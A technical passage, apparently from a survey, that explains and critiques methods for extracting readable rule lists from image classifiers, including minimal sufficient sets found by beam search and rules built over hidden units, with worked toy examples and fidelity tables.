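*AtomEx* comes closest to using the full procedure on an image model, although it produces scorecards instead of rule lists and uses the classifier's internal values. It builds its vocabulary by grouping small regions that the classifier represents similarly, and people name the groups afterwards. It then fits a scorecard to the classifier's yes-or-no decisions for one class. In one example, an image needs 5 points to be classified as a "school bus". A bus earns 14 for parts such as windows and yellow panels, and an ambulance earns 2 for its wheels.

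The 98.4% fidelity is an average over 20 randomly chosen classes. It gives equal weight to images the classifier accepts and images it rejects, so always answering "no" would score 50%. But most of the rejected images were easy because they showed something quite different. When the rejected images came only from the five most similar classes, fidelity fell to 67% for beagles and 85% for school buses. Anyone extracting a rule list should therefore include many rejected images from similar classes, both when building the list and when testing it.

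### Signs that the extraction has failed

If the rules change when somebody repeats the extraction with a different random seed or sample of photographs, that is a warning sign. Letham and colleagues built their stroke list five times on overlapping sets of patients, and all five lists had the same length and shared many conditions. *CFIRE* reports a less reassuring case, in which two explainers produced different rules for the same network predicting blood donation. The time since a person's last donation appeared only in the rule for donating when the explainer was LIME, and only in the rule for not donating when it was Integrated Gradients. The f-scores were 0.899 and 0.895, so agreement with the network gave almost no reason to prefer either version.

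*CFIRE* calls its method robust because f-scores varied little across the 50 networks for each table, but similar scores can come from different rules. It is better to report how many rules recur between runs and how often the resulting lists agree on new photographs. If the lists agree on 97% of photographs but use different predicates, any of them may predict the model's answers well, though the choice of predicates is largely arbitrary.

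Even when CORELS certifies a list as optimal, many others may score nearly as well. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* extends CORELS to find every list whose score is close to the best. A check that takes less computation is to remove each chosen rule from the candidates in turn and run CORELS again. *Fairwashing* uses this kind of enumeration to study lists built to mislead, but an auditor can use it to learn which rules are replaceable. If removing the blurred-edge rule raises the best score only from 0.092 to 0.095, another rule can replace it with little loss.

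If the default classifies most of the images, the penalty may be too high for a rare class. When a detector flags 2% of photographs, a list with only the default "authentic" has a CORELS score of 0.02. With $\lambda$ = 0.02, no rule can improve on that score, however well it picks out the flagged images. The remedy is to lower $\lambda$ or use a sample with more flagged photographs, and then test fidelity on the natural mix.

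Some rules may also be based on only a few images. CORELS partly prevents this, because every rule in an optimal list must decide at least a share $\lambda$ of the training images. With 1,000 photographs and $\lambda$ = 0.01, the minimum is ten, which is still too few to establish high consistency. With $\lambda$ = 0.001, one photograph is enough. RuleMatrix lets users hide rules with low support or consistency, but it keeps them in the list as collapsed entries. Deleting them would pass their photographs to later rules or the default, so the shortened list would need a new fidelity measurement.

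## Building a list from image parts that suffice for the answer

The learning programs described so far use only a table of predicates and answers, but Vasu and colleagues return to the photographs. They blur everything except a few objects, run the classifier again, and look for small groups of objects that keep the score high on their own. Those groups become the conditions of the rules. "Curtain" can therefore appear in a rule only if it helped keep the score high in at least one photograph, whereas a program working from a table might choose it just because bedrooms tend to have curtains.

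### Which parts are enough

Let $S$ be a group of labelled objects in an image $x$, and let $x_S$ be the image with everything outside $S$ blurred. The group is sufficient for class $y$ if

$$f_y(x_S) \ge 0.95 \, f_y(x)$$

It is a minimal sufficient set if no smaller group inside it also passes this test. One image can have several such sets.

The idea comes from *One Explanation is Not Enough*, which used patches instead of objects and a threshold of 90%. For 80% of the photographs in a large public collection, ten or fewer of the 49 patches were enough. Vasu and colleagues also draw on its observation that an image often contains several separate pieces of evidence, each sufficient alone. The support for this is weaker than it looks. The earlier paper's widest search found an average of 1.87 non-overlapping sets per image, but another of its tables shows only one such set for 79% of images.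 These figures can't both be right if the two tables cover the same images.

The test uses only the score for one class, so a set of image parts can pass even if the classifier would label it differently from the full image. Suppose a photograph scores 0.40 for "bedroom" and 0.35 for "hotel room", while the bed alone scores 0.39 for "bedroom" and 0.45 for "hotel room". The bed passes, although the classifier would label it "hotel room". Users of the method should also check the label, which takes no extra queries.

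### Searching one photograph

A photograph with 20 objects has over a million possible groups, so Vasu and colleagues use a beam search, which follows only the most promising groups:

1. Blur the whole image.
2. Add one object to each group kept so far, in every possible way, and query the classifier.
3. Set aside the groups that pass the 95% test. Of those that fail, keep the $B$ with the highest scores and return to step 2.
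4. When no groups remain, delete every collected group that contains a smaller collected group.

Take an invented photograph A with a bed, a wall, a lamp and a rug. The classifier gives it a score of 0.80 for "bedroom", so a group needs at least 0.76 to pass. With $B$ = 2, the search goes like this:

| Objects shown | Scores | Pass | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | bed 0.60, wall 0.30, lamp 0.25, rug 0.10 | none | bed; wall |
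| Two | bed + wall 0.78, bed + lamp 0.77, bed + rug 0.65, wall + lamp 0.50, wall + rug 0.35 | bed + wall; bed + lamp | bed + rug; wall + lamp |
| Three | bed + wall + rug 0.79, bed + lamp + rug 0.79, bed + wall + lamp 0.79, wall + lamp + rug 0.78 | all four | none |

The final step deletes three of the last four groups because each contains "bed + wall" or "bed + lamp". The search returns "bed + wall", "bed + lamp" and "wall + lamp + rug".

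Suppose the lamp and the rug together would have scored 0.77. The search never tried that pair because it had dropped both objects after the first round. "Wall + lamp + rug" is therefore not minimal, but a reader can't tell this from the output.

Vasu and colleagues prove that every group the search returns passes the 95% test. They also prove that the search returns exactly the minimal sufficient sets if the beam is wide enough to keep every group that fails and the score never falls when more objects become visible. They claim in their theorem that the returned groups are non-redundant even without these conditions, but their proof only rules out redundancy among the groups that the search collected.

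The experiments fell far short of meeting the first condition. They used a beam width of 3 and tried up to five additions to each group, so they tested at most 15 groups per round, whereas a photograph with 20 objects has 190 pairs. The paper doesn't explain how the program picks the five. In the peer-review record of *Beyond Local Explanations*, the 2025 predecessor of this work, the researchers report that a beam width of 5 and a depth of 20 brought no significant benefit. This is weak evidence that the narrower beam was enough, because a slightly wider beam can miss the same sets.

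### When showing more lowers the score

Vasu and colleagues' own results violate the second condition, that showing more objects never lowers the score. Under that condition, Fid−, the score of the kept part divided by the score of the full image, could not exceed 1, but it averaged 1.029 for one network and data set. They explain that blurring can remove a strong cue for another class. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes it doesn't happen.

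Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, report a small set of pixels that was enough for a network to recognize a ladybug. When they added a few more pixels from the same photograph, the network classified the image as a newt, although it classified the full photograph as a ladybug. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that adding features to a sufficient set can make it insufficient when the explanation covers a single input, but not when the explanation is global.

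Since the beam search stops extending a group once it passes, it would miss a case where the bed alone passes but the bed and sofa together fail. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a group "super sufficient" if it stays sufficient whatever else becomes visible. Vasu and colleagues in effect assume that every sufficient group is super sufficient. One check that needs little compute is to reveal a few other objects at random alongside each group the search returns and count how often the score falls below the threshold.

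### A formula for one class

Searching every photograph produces thousands of sets, which the program must condense into a readable list. For a single class, Vasu and colleagues do this greedily by choosing the set that is minimal and sufficient in the most photographs, removing those photographs, and repeating until none are left.

Here are four invented photographs, including the one from the search above:

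| Photograph | Objects | Classifier's answer | Minimal sufficient sets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | bed, wall, lamp, rug | bedroom | bed + wall; bed + lamp; wall + lamp + rug |
| B | bed, wall | bedroom | bed |
| C | bed, wall, sofa | bedroom | bed + wall; wall + sofa |
| D | bed, wall, sofa | living room | wall + sofa |

For "bedroom", "bed + wall" comes first because it explains A and C. Only B remains, and "bed" explains it. The formula is "bed and wall (67%) or bed (33%)".

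Finding the shortest possible formula is again a minimum set cover problem, but the greedy method guarantees a limit on the formula's length. If $m$ sets are enough to cover $n$ photographs, the method uses at most $m \ln n$ sets, by Vasu and colleagues' theorem. For example, if five sets can cover 100 photographs, it uses no more than 23. The guarantee applies only to the formula's length for the photographs used to build it, and doesn't extend to new ones.

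In the published formula for "bedroom", the figure of 26% for "bed" means that the bed alone is a minimal sufficient set in 26% of the photographs the classifier calls bedrooms. The figure is easily misread as the share of bedrooms that contain a bed, or as the chance that a photograph with a bed will be called a bedroom.

To judge the rule "if bed, then bedroom", one needs to know how many photographs of every kind contain a bed. Suppose that a classifier calls 100 of 1,000 photographs bedrooms, and that 90 of these contain a bed. If 30 of the other 900 also contain one, the rule has a support of 12% and a consistency of 75%. This calculation doesn't use the share of bedrooms in which the bed alone suffices for the answer. Dadvar and colleagues give both support and consistency for their similar-looking rule, "if bed then bedroom".

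If the bed alone suffices in a photograph, "wall and bed" can't be minimal there. The photographs behind the formula's terms "bed" (26%), "wall and bed" (25%) and "wall, floor and bed" (3%) therefore don't overlap, and their shares can be added. In 54% of the photographs that the classifier calls bedrooms, one of these three groups was enough to keep the score up. This is useful evidence about how the classifier responds to beds, but it isn't a classification rule.

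### An ordered list for several classes

The formulas for different classes can overlap, so Vasu and colleagues also build one ordered list for all classes. For each set of image parts, the program counts the remaining photographs in which the set is minimal and sufficient, and finds the classifier's most common answer among them. Photographs with any other answer count as errors. The program picks the set with the fewest errors, breaks ties in favour of the set that explains more photographs, and removes those photographs. The list's default is the most common answer overall.

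On the four photographs, "bed + wall" explains two bedrooms without error, so it goes first. "Wall + sofa" also explains two, but one is a bedroom and the other a living room. Once A and C are gone, "bed" explains B and "wall + sofa" explains D, both without error, so their order doesn't matter:

> If bed and wall, bedroom;
> else if bed, bedroom;
> else if wall and sofa, living room;
> else bedroom.

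This procedure finds a list that reproduces all the classifier's answers on the photographs used to build it whenever such a list can be made from these sets. Vasu and colleagues prove this by showing that an error-free choice never prevents a later one, since it only removes photographs. The theorem gives no guarantee when no such list exists.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure a short list. The list may contain as many rules as there are sets or photographs, whichever is smaller. The order of preference makes this worse, because a set that explains one photograph without error ranks above a set that explains 200 with one error. The top of a list could therefore consist mostly of rules based on a single photograph each. Requiring a minimum support would prevent this, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

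### Can the list classify a new photograph?

In the toy example, photograph D shows a one-room flat with a bed, a wall and a sofa. Because the photograph contains a bed and a wall, someone reading the list would stop at the first rule and answer "bedroom", but the classifier's answer is "living room".

The program got D right because it checks whether a rule's objects form a minimal sufficient set in that photograph, not just whether they are present. In D, only "wall + sofa" is such a set. The list agrees with the classifier on all four photographs when matched this way, but on only three when matched by the presence of objects. No other list could do better by presence, because C and D contain the same objects but the classifier gives them different answers.

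Matching by minimal sets avoids that limit only by querying the classifier about the photograph being matched. The beam search also takes the class as an input, so we need the classifier's answer before we can use the list to predict it. Such a list therefore can't replace the classifier, though it may summarize the classifier's behaviour well.

Vasu and colleagues build the list using minimal sets and write that the first matching condition determines a photograph's class, but they don't specify what counts as a match for a new photograph. *Beyond Local Explanations* also relies on matching by minimal sets for its coverage figures, but it is clearer about its unordered formulas, stating that a global explanation "does not provide a direct classification rule".

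Anyone who wants a usable list should match by presence and measure fidelity again, which requires only object labels and the classifier's answers for some new photographs. Giving the minimal sets as candidate conditions to a program such as CORELS would probably be better still, since it would choose and order them by how well they work when matched by presence.

### Results on rooms and objects

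The experiments used two image collections with human labels, ADE20K and Pascal-Parts. ADE20K shows rooms and streets, and Vasu and colleagues used its ten largest scene categories. Pascal-Parts contains photographs of objects with labelled parts. The classifiers were VGG-19, an older convolutional network, and ViT-B, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Both were about 90% accurate.

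| Images | Classifier | Agreement of the list | Fid+ (lower is better) | Fid− (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | VGG-19 | 73.51% | 0.113 | 0.992 |
| ADE20K | ViT-B | 75.69% | 0.314 | 1.029 |
| Pascal-Parts | VGG-19 | 50.32% | 0.219 | 0.961 |
| Pascal-Parts | ViT-B | 53.49% | 0.339 | 0.955 |

The two fidelity columns describe the one-class formulas, not the list. Vasu and colleagues measured agreement on validation images but don't report how often the default answer alone would have matched the classifier. Without that figure, it is hard to tell how much the rules contribute. If they matched images by minimal sets, the agreement column also overstates the agreement a reader could achieve with the list alone.

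Fid+ here is the share of the score that remains after blurring every object in the minimal sets. On ADE20K, ViT-B kept almost three times as much as VGG-19. Vasu and colleagues attribute this to richer representations in ViT-B, and suggest that finding more sets would account for the remaining score. The narrow beam search may well have missed some sets. But ViT-B might also be better at recognizing blurred objects, in which case a longer search wouldn't help. The standard deviation was 0.378, larger than the average of 0.314, so the share must have varied greatly between images.

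Results for one classifier may not carry over to another. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) found that minimal sufficient sets of pixels differ in size and position between network designs, and that they are larger for images the network misclassified. Larger sets of objects are less likely to recur in other photographs, so a list built this way may do worst on the classifier's mistakes, which are often what an auditor wants to understand. Reporting agreement separately for the classifier's correct and incorrect answers would show whether this happens.

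### Two different figures of 85%

Vasu and colleagues claim that the list explains about 85% of the classifier's behaviour. They calculate this by dividing the list's agreement with the classifier, 75.69%, by the classifier's accuracy, about 90%. This method can give figures above 100%, such as 106% for a list that agrees with the classifier on 95% of images.

The division would be wrong even if the 75.69% were accuracy against the true labels, because the two accuracies would show only that the list agrees with the classifier on somewhere between 66% and 86% of images.

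The other 85% is the validation coverage of the one-class formulas for "street" and "bedroom", reached with only 20 conditions. It doesn't measure how many kitchens or offices the same formulas would match. It also comes from only two classes. In *Beyond Local Explanations*, a similar method covered only about half of the images on average over all ADE20K classes, for each of three networks, including VGG-19.

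### What blurring leaves and what it adds

All these results depend on how the classifier responds to partly blurred photographs. Blurring should ideally remove an object and change nothing else, but it can leave part of the object recognizable and can also produce a picture unlike any in the classifier's training data.

A large bed still shows as a pale rectangle in the middle of a room after blurring, which may be why "wall" alone was sufficient in 4% of the bedroom photographs. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) similarly found that, in maps of defects on silicon wafers, blurring a compact defect can preserve enough of it for the classifier to remain confident. Blurring regions instead of setting them to zero changed the ranking of the explanations being tested.

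Blacking out the regions removes more but looks less natural. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant regions changes the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Such errors consistently favoured one class, a problem known as missingness bias.

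To measure it, hide random parts of many images and compare how often the classifier gives each answer before and after. If $p_c$ is the share of original images that get answer $c$, and $q_c$ is the share after hiding, the bias is

$$\sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

The bias is zero if blurring doesn't change the share of photographs that receive each label. If the hypothetical detector flags 30% of the original photographs as manipulated but 60% of the partly blurred ones, the bias is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7) = 0.19. Many groups of objects would then seem sufficient for "manipulated" simply because the rest of the photograph was blurred.

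That outcome is quite likely for a detector of this kind. Vasu and colleagues soften the boundary between the visible and blurred regions because a sharp outline could reveal the hidden object. In a portrait, this puts a blurred edge around the face, which is the condition in the first rule of the invented list.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias by fitting a linear adjustment to the classifier's scores, so that its answers for partly hidden images match its answers for the originals more often. This requires only the scores. But the resulting explanations describe the classifier together with the adjustment, so the rules should be tested against the original classifier.

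Choosing a better fill is difficult. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) compared common fills such as noise, single colours and local averages, and found none that both removed the information and kept the images close to the network's normal inputs. The paper is especially relevant to beam search because it also tested a procedure that starts from an emptied image and adds parts back. That procedure got 80% of its score from images that were still far from normal. With most fills, the network made confident predictions even when nothing of the original image was left.

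Vasu and colleagues plan to try inpainting as the replacement, in which a generative model fills the gap with plausible content. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) argues that inpainting keeps images realistic, unlike masking and blurring. Picard and colleagues report that it doesn't resolve the trade-off. Inpainting can also add a new object that the classifier responds to.

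A reviewer of *Beyond Local Explanations* asked how much the width of the blur filter mattered. The researchers replied that for one network, ResNet101, test coverage changed by only about 1.5% as the width varied from 11 to 91. They had chosen 51, which gave the highest coverage. But coverage measures how often sets recur between images, so it could stay the same while the sets changed. Nor does it show whether the classifier treats blurred pictures normally. Picking the width with the best test coverage also makes the reported coverage slightly too high.

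The reviewer also questioned the 95% threshold. The researchers answered that it should ideally be 100%, and that the 5% margin allows for variation caused by the blur. They argued that lower thresholds would give explanations that don't track the classifier's original decision.

### Enough, but not needed

Kelly and Chockler's stricter "multi-context" sufficient explanation is a smallest set of pixels that preserves the answer under every fill in a chosen collection. If the collection includes every picture that could surround those pixels, this becomes the logician's definition of a sufficient reason. Vasu and colleagues' sets pass a much weaker test, which uses one photograph and one kind of blur. They write in their abstract that satisfying the formula "guarantees that the model yields a high score". That holds for the partly blurred images the program tested, but not for every photograph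 containing the named objects.

The two papers also use "complete" differently:

| Term | Test |
|---|---|
| Sufficient (Vasu and colleagues) | with only these objects visible, the class keeps 95% of its score |
| Sufficient (Kelly and Chockler) | with only these pixels visible, the answer stays the same |
| Necessary (Kelly and Chockler) | with these pixels hidden, the answer changes |
| Complete (Kelly and Chockler) | one set of pixels is both sufficient and necessary |
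| Complete (Vasu and colleagues) | the collection contains all of an image's minimal sufficient sets |

Kelly and Chockler's program can also require a minimum confidence. In one photograph of a washbasin, a tiny set of pixels kept the answer, but confidence fell from 0.60 to 0.04, so the set would fail the 95% test. Across three networks, the sets that kept the answer covered about 4% of the image on average. Sets that were both sufficient and necessary, and also matched the original confidence, covered about 53%. Finding any of these sets exactly is intractable in general, so the program approximates them too.

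In the invented photograph A, the classifier does not need the bed, although a rule based on either of the two sufficient sets that contain it could suggest otherwise. With only the bed hidden, the wall, lamp and rug still score 0.78, compared with 0.80 for the full photograph. Bringing the score below the threshold requires hiding at least one object from every sufficient set, for example by hiding the bed and the lamp together.

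## Reading rules from the network's hidden units

The predicates in earlier sections describe photographs, so rules can only use features that the vocabulary names. Anyone who can record the network's internal activations can build predicates from those instead. For example, "hidden unit 41 is above 2.5" can be checked for any photograph without first guessing what the unit responds to. These rules refer to the network's internal features, but a rule may still use a unit that is merely correlated with the ones the network relies on.

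The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on a collection of photographs and record the values of the units in one layer.
2. Set a threshold for each unit, which turns its values into "on" or "off".
3. Learn rules that predict the network's answers from the on and off values.
4. Look at what switches each unit on and give the unit a name.

The third step is the same as learning from any other table of predicates. The fourth is the riskiest, because a reader can't interpret "if unit 41 is on, manipulated" until somebody names the unit.

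### ERIC and NeSyFOLD

In two systems, researchers developed this procedure for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and record how strongly each filter responds at every position. Both reduce each filter's responses to one number per image and treat the filter as a single unit.

In *ERIC*, Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) counted a filter as on if its response to an image exceeded its average response over the training images. They fitted a decision tree to the on and off values and turned its paths into rules. They tested the method on all ten sets of three classes from five kinds of road scene. The 25 rules for desert roads, forest roads and streets used only 33 of the 512 filters in the network's last convolutional layer. Across the ten sets, the rules were on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the network on validation images, with gaps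 ranging from 0.1 to 20.8 points.

One of the rules, with names filled in by hand, is "if crowd and not grass, street". Townsend and colleagues point out that nobody would define a street this way, but the rule makes sense for a network trained only on three kinds of road. Both the network and the rules classified a forest photograph with people and no grass as "street".

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, set the threshold by a formula that also takes account of how much the responses vary:

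$$\theta = 0.6 \times \text{mean} + 0.7 \times \text{standard deviation}$$

A filter with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3 gets a threshold of 3.3, so only unusually strong responses count. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold is 1.55, which is below the mean. The rule learner then produces an ordered list of rules, each of which can have exceptions. An example is "if bathtub and not bed, then bathroom, unless exception 1 applies", where a further rule defines exception 1.

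They also retrained each network with a method called Elite BackProp, which pushes it to use only a few filters per class, and extracted rules again. Size in this table is the total number of conditions in the rules:

| Images | Network's accuracy | ERIC: fidelity, size | NeSyFOLD: fidelity, size | NeSyFOLD after retraining: fidelity, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97% | 0.89, 52 | 0.93, 28 | 0.93, 12 |
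| 3 kinds of room | 94% | 0.82, 118 | 0.85, 49 | 0.87, 16 |
| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 0.65, 171 | 0.67, 131 | 0.70, 30 |
| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 0.39, 208 | 0.46, 131 | 0.49, 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 0.73, 626 | 0.75, 418 | 0.85, 99 |

Padalkar and colleagues report an average fidelity of 0.78 for NeSyFOLD and 0.70 for ERIC. But NeSyFOLD's average covers seven data sets, while ERIC's covers only the five in the table, because ERIC's developers had not published its fidelity for the other two. On the same five, NeSyFOLD averages 0.73, so its advantage is about 0.03 rather than 0.08. Its reduction in rule-list size is much clearer.

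The traffic signs show that an accurate network doesn't guarantee good rules. The network was right on 98% of them, but the rules extracted from the original network matched its answers on only 75%. Padalkar and colleagues attribute this to information lost when continuous values become on or off. Suppose that the invented detector flags a photograph when the sum of two units exceeds 3, and that each unit counts as on above 1. The detector flags a photograph with values of 2 and 2 but not one with values of 1.1 and 1.1. Both units are on in both cases, so no rule over these two predicates can tell the photographs apart. Including other units might separate them, but it would make the rules longer.

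### VisionLogic

ERIC and NeSyFOLD let the rule learner choose the units. Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VISIONLOGIC*, choose them by how much they add to the network's score. Their method exists in two quite different versions. The revised one applies to classifiers whose last layer computes the score of each class $k$ as a weighted sum:

$$F_k(x) = b_k + \sum_j W_{kj}\, z_j(x)$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of unit $j$, $W_{kj}$ is its weight for class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. For each image, the program sorts the units by how much they add to the score of the class the network chose. It then adds each unit's contributions to the scores of all classes, one unit at a time, and stops as soon as the chosen class has the highest score.

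Suppose the invented detector calls a photograph manipulated:

| Added | Score for "manipulated" | Score for "authentic" |
|---|---|---|
| constants only | 0 | 3.0 |
| unit 41 (adds 3.0 and 0.5) | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| unit 7 (adds 1.0 and 0.2) | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The program selects units 41 and 7. Setting every other unit to zero would leave the answer unchanged.

However, the program sorts units only by how much they add to the winning class's score. A unit that added 5.0 to both classes' scores would come first, although it cannot affect the answer. This may help explain why some units are selected for so many classes. In ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the program selected the same unit in at least 1% of the training images for 534 of the 1,000 classes.

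A unit's threshold for a class is the lowest value the unit takes among the training images of that class for which the program selected it, or the highest if the unit's values are negative. A single image can therefore set the threshold. If the program selects unit 41 for 100 manipulated photographs, and the unit is above 2.0 in 99 of them but at 0.3 in the last, the threshold is 0.3. As a result, a unit can be on in most images of a class without mattering much. For one class in a vision transformer, a unit was on in 78.1% of images, but the program selected it for only 10.0%.

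On new images, 96% to 98% of the selected units, depending on the network, had a predicate for the class and passed its threshold. This follows almost entirely from how Geng, Jiang and colleagues set the thresholds, although they call it strong generalization. When a threshold is the lowest of 100 values, another value from the same source has only about a 1% chance of falling below it.

None of these figures measures fidelity as the term is used for a rule list. The selected units always reproduce the network's answer because the program keeps adding units until they do. It uses the units' exact values and weights, not just whether each unit is on or off. The revised version doesn't test whether the on and off values alone predict the class. It produces a collection of predicates for each class instead of class rules, and a reader needs the network's answer to know which collection to use.

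The first version, from March 2025, did form class rules, but they were very long. It reported about 9 predicates per image and 567 per class for the convolutional network ResNet, and 54 and 1,227 for the transformer Swin. The revised counts, which are medians, are far lower:

| Network | On, per image | Selected, per image | In the class's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
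| ViT-B/16 | 7 | 3 | 95 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 9 | 4 | 81 |
| Swin-T | 15 | 7 | 133 |

The method's rules have become much easier to read, mostly because they have to meet a weaker requirement. Seven predicates are few enough to study, unlike 567, but nobody has shown that those seven are enough to recognize a class.

### Tying a unit to part of the picture

To find out what a unit responds to, the program makes a heatmap for that unit instead of for the class. It draws boxes around the strongest areas, blurs the image inside them and runs the network again. If the unit is still on, the program includes weaker areas and tries again, then repeats the search with a second kind of heatmap. It accepts the first boxes that switch the unit off. The first version of the program filled the boxes with noise instead of blurring them.

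The revised search succeeded for 274 of 276 units tested in photographs with a vision transformer, and for 116 of 129 with ResNet. But the accepted boxes covered a median of 24% of the picture for the transformer and 46% for ResNet. Geng, Jiang and colleagues also placed rectangles of about the same area at random, and these still switched off 105 of the 129 ResNet units (81%). The heatmaps help, since they led to more successes and smaller boxes. But because random rectangles usually pass the test too, passing it is weak evidence of what a unit responds to. Blurring half a picture would probably switch off many units regardless of their meaning.

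They acknowledge that a unit may also react to the blur itself. For a detector of manipulated photographs, filling a box with noise instead of blurring it is no safer, because the noise then differs between regions, which is the second condition in the invented list.

The boxes can still help people predict a network's answers. In one experiment, 465 participants across three tasks studied example photographs and then guessed the network's answers for new ones. For huskies and wolves, accuracy in the last of three sessions was 91.0% with the boxes and 70.3% without any explanation. For two kinds of fox, it was 82.9% with the boxes and 84.1% without. The participants saw no rules, so the experiment did not test whether the predicates help.

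### Rules for an altered network

NeSyFOLD's shortest rules come from retrained networks, so they describe those networks and not the originals. NeSyViT (2025) extends the approach to vision transformers and has the same problem, because it adds a layer and trains it before extracting rules. The new layer might combine the original network's features differently, or use information that the original classifier ignored.

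Rules extracted from an altered network can be checked by measuring their fidelity to the original network. If the only figures available are the rules' fidelity to the altered network and the altered network's fidelity to the original, they still give a lower limit. For example, if the rules match the altered network on 95% of images and the altered network matches the original on 90%, the rules must match the original on at least 85%.

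*Fidex and FidexGlo* (Bologna, Boutay and colleagues, 2025) also adds a layer, but directly after the input. The layer rescales each input value and rounds it to one of a fixed number of steps. The boundaries between steps give exact conditions, such as "this pixel is below 0.11". To explain one image, the program builds a rule by repeatedly adding the condition that most improves agreement with the network. It then combines the rules for many images into a rule set.

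These rules refer to inputs, not hidden units, but the method requires more than query access. Someone has to insert the extra layer, using averages and standard deviations from the training data, and train the network with it in place. An auditor who receives a finished network could add the layer afterwards, but would have to check whether the rounding changes the network's outputs.

Rules about single pixels are hard to read, so *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches* (Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) adds conditions about small patches. One network estimates how likely each patch is to belong to each class, and a second classifies the image from these estimates and the pixels. A condition might require that the patch at a certain position have an estimated probability of at least 68% of being part of a "0".

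| Images | Rules | Reported fidelity | Images no rule matches | Fidelity where a rule matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 1,825 | 99.1% | 2.1% | 99.0% |
| ten kinds of object and animal | 22,233 | 76.6% | 24.4% | 69.0% |
| faces, happy or not | 7,277 | 91.5% | 16.0% | 89.9% |

The reported fidelity counts an image as agreement if no rule matches it. The last column excludes those images, which makes little difference for digits but a lot for objects and animals. In the objects and animals data set, the average rule matched only six of the 50,000 training images. Each of the 22,233 rules is short enough to read, but together they are closer to a catalogue of examples than to a description of the model.

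### Which layers short rules can describe

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, tried to explain a network one layer at a time by looking for a rule that describes each unit in terms of the units in the layer directly below. They used M-of-N rules, which require at least M of N conditions to hold. For example, "2 of {A, B, not C}" means "(A and B) or (A and not C) or (B and not C)". This form suits neural networks because a unit also adds up evidence from many inputs. However, it can hide a lot of complexity, as in one of their rules that requires 5 of 13 conditions and would take 1,287 separate ANDs to write out.

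They scored each rule by its error plus a penalty for its complexity, which is scaled so that the most complex rule possible has a complexity of 1. The search sorts the lower units by the size of their weights and tries every M for the first N of them. It can miss better rules, so they compared it with CORELS on small networks. At similar complexity on one layer, CORELS reached 93.4% accuracy and the M-of-N search reached 90.3%. On another network, CORELS ran out of memory.

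Compact rules fitted the last layer, which turns the final hidden units into class scores, very well. Here accuracy means agreement between the rule and the unit it describes:

| Images | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| faces of different people | 0.024 | 99.9% |
| handwritten digits | 0.06 | 98.7% |
| items of clothing | 0.06 | 98.8% |

If the threshold on an output unit roughly separates one digit from the other nine, a rule that always predicts "off" is right about 90% of the time, so 98.7% is less impressive than it sounds. The paper also reports an average error of 0.013% for one network's last layer, which is probably a proportion of 0.013, or 1.3%, with a percent sign added by mistake.

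Rules were much harder to extract from the inner layers. In the third of four layers, no rule was both short and accurate, even though each rule was given the true values from the layer below, which kept errors from carrying over. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that many inputs each matter too little to be included in the rule but matter a great deal together. They conclude that rule extraction may be impossible as a general way to explain a network's internal logic. Even the last layer isn't always easy to explain. In a network pre-trained as an autoencoder, they describe this layer as highly explainable in the abstract but report in the results section that no accurate rules of any complexity existed for it.

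Later work fits the same pattern. Townsend and colleagues found that rules from later layers generally matched the network better. When they chained rules through several layers, accuracy fell and the number of conditions grew exponentially. The revised VisionLogic uses only the units that feed the last layer, where the score is a simple sum.

In *NEUROLOGIC*, Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of depth in a transformer that sorts social media posts into four emotions. For each class, they picked the 15 units that best separated it from the others, each at its best threshold. They wrote each distinct pattern of on and off values as an AND, joined the patterns with OR to form a rule, and used a decision tree to shorten the rule.

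| Layer | Accuracy of the rules | Combinations of conditions, all classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.9% | 240 |
| 3 | 62.8% | 280 |
| 5 | 78.9% | 149 |
| 6 | 80.6% | 114 |

The transformer's accuracy was also 80.6%, but at that accuracy the rules and the transformer might agree on as few as 61% of posts. The result doesn't contradict the 2020 finding, because these rules predict the final answer directly from one layer, whereas Odense and d'Avila Garcez tried to explain how each layer produces the next. The inputs were short texts, so the figures may not carry over to images.

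### A wrong rule or a wrong name

A rule over hidden units can mislead because it predicts the network's answer badly, or because a unit has been given the wrong name, even if the rule predicts well. Fidelity measured with the recorded unit values detects only the first error, since changing "blurred edge" to "bathtub" throughout the list would not change the fidelity.

Suppose somebody looks at a few photographs that switch on unit 41 in the invented detector and names the unit "blurred edge". The unit is on in 130 of the 1,000 photographs, and the detector flags 125 of them, so the rule "if unit 41 is on, manipulated" has a consistency of 96%. But 60 of the 130 photographs have no blurred edge, and another 50 photographs have one while the unit is off, so the name is wrong for 110 photographs.

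Both the rule for unit 41 and its version in words look sound, but the version in words doesn't describe the unit. Testing it wouldn't reveal the mistake, because "if blurred edge, manipulated" has a consistency of 95%. To test the name, people have to label photographs for blurred edges without seeing the unit's values, and then compare their labels with those values.

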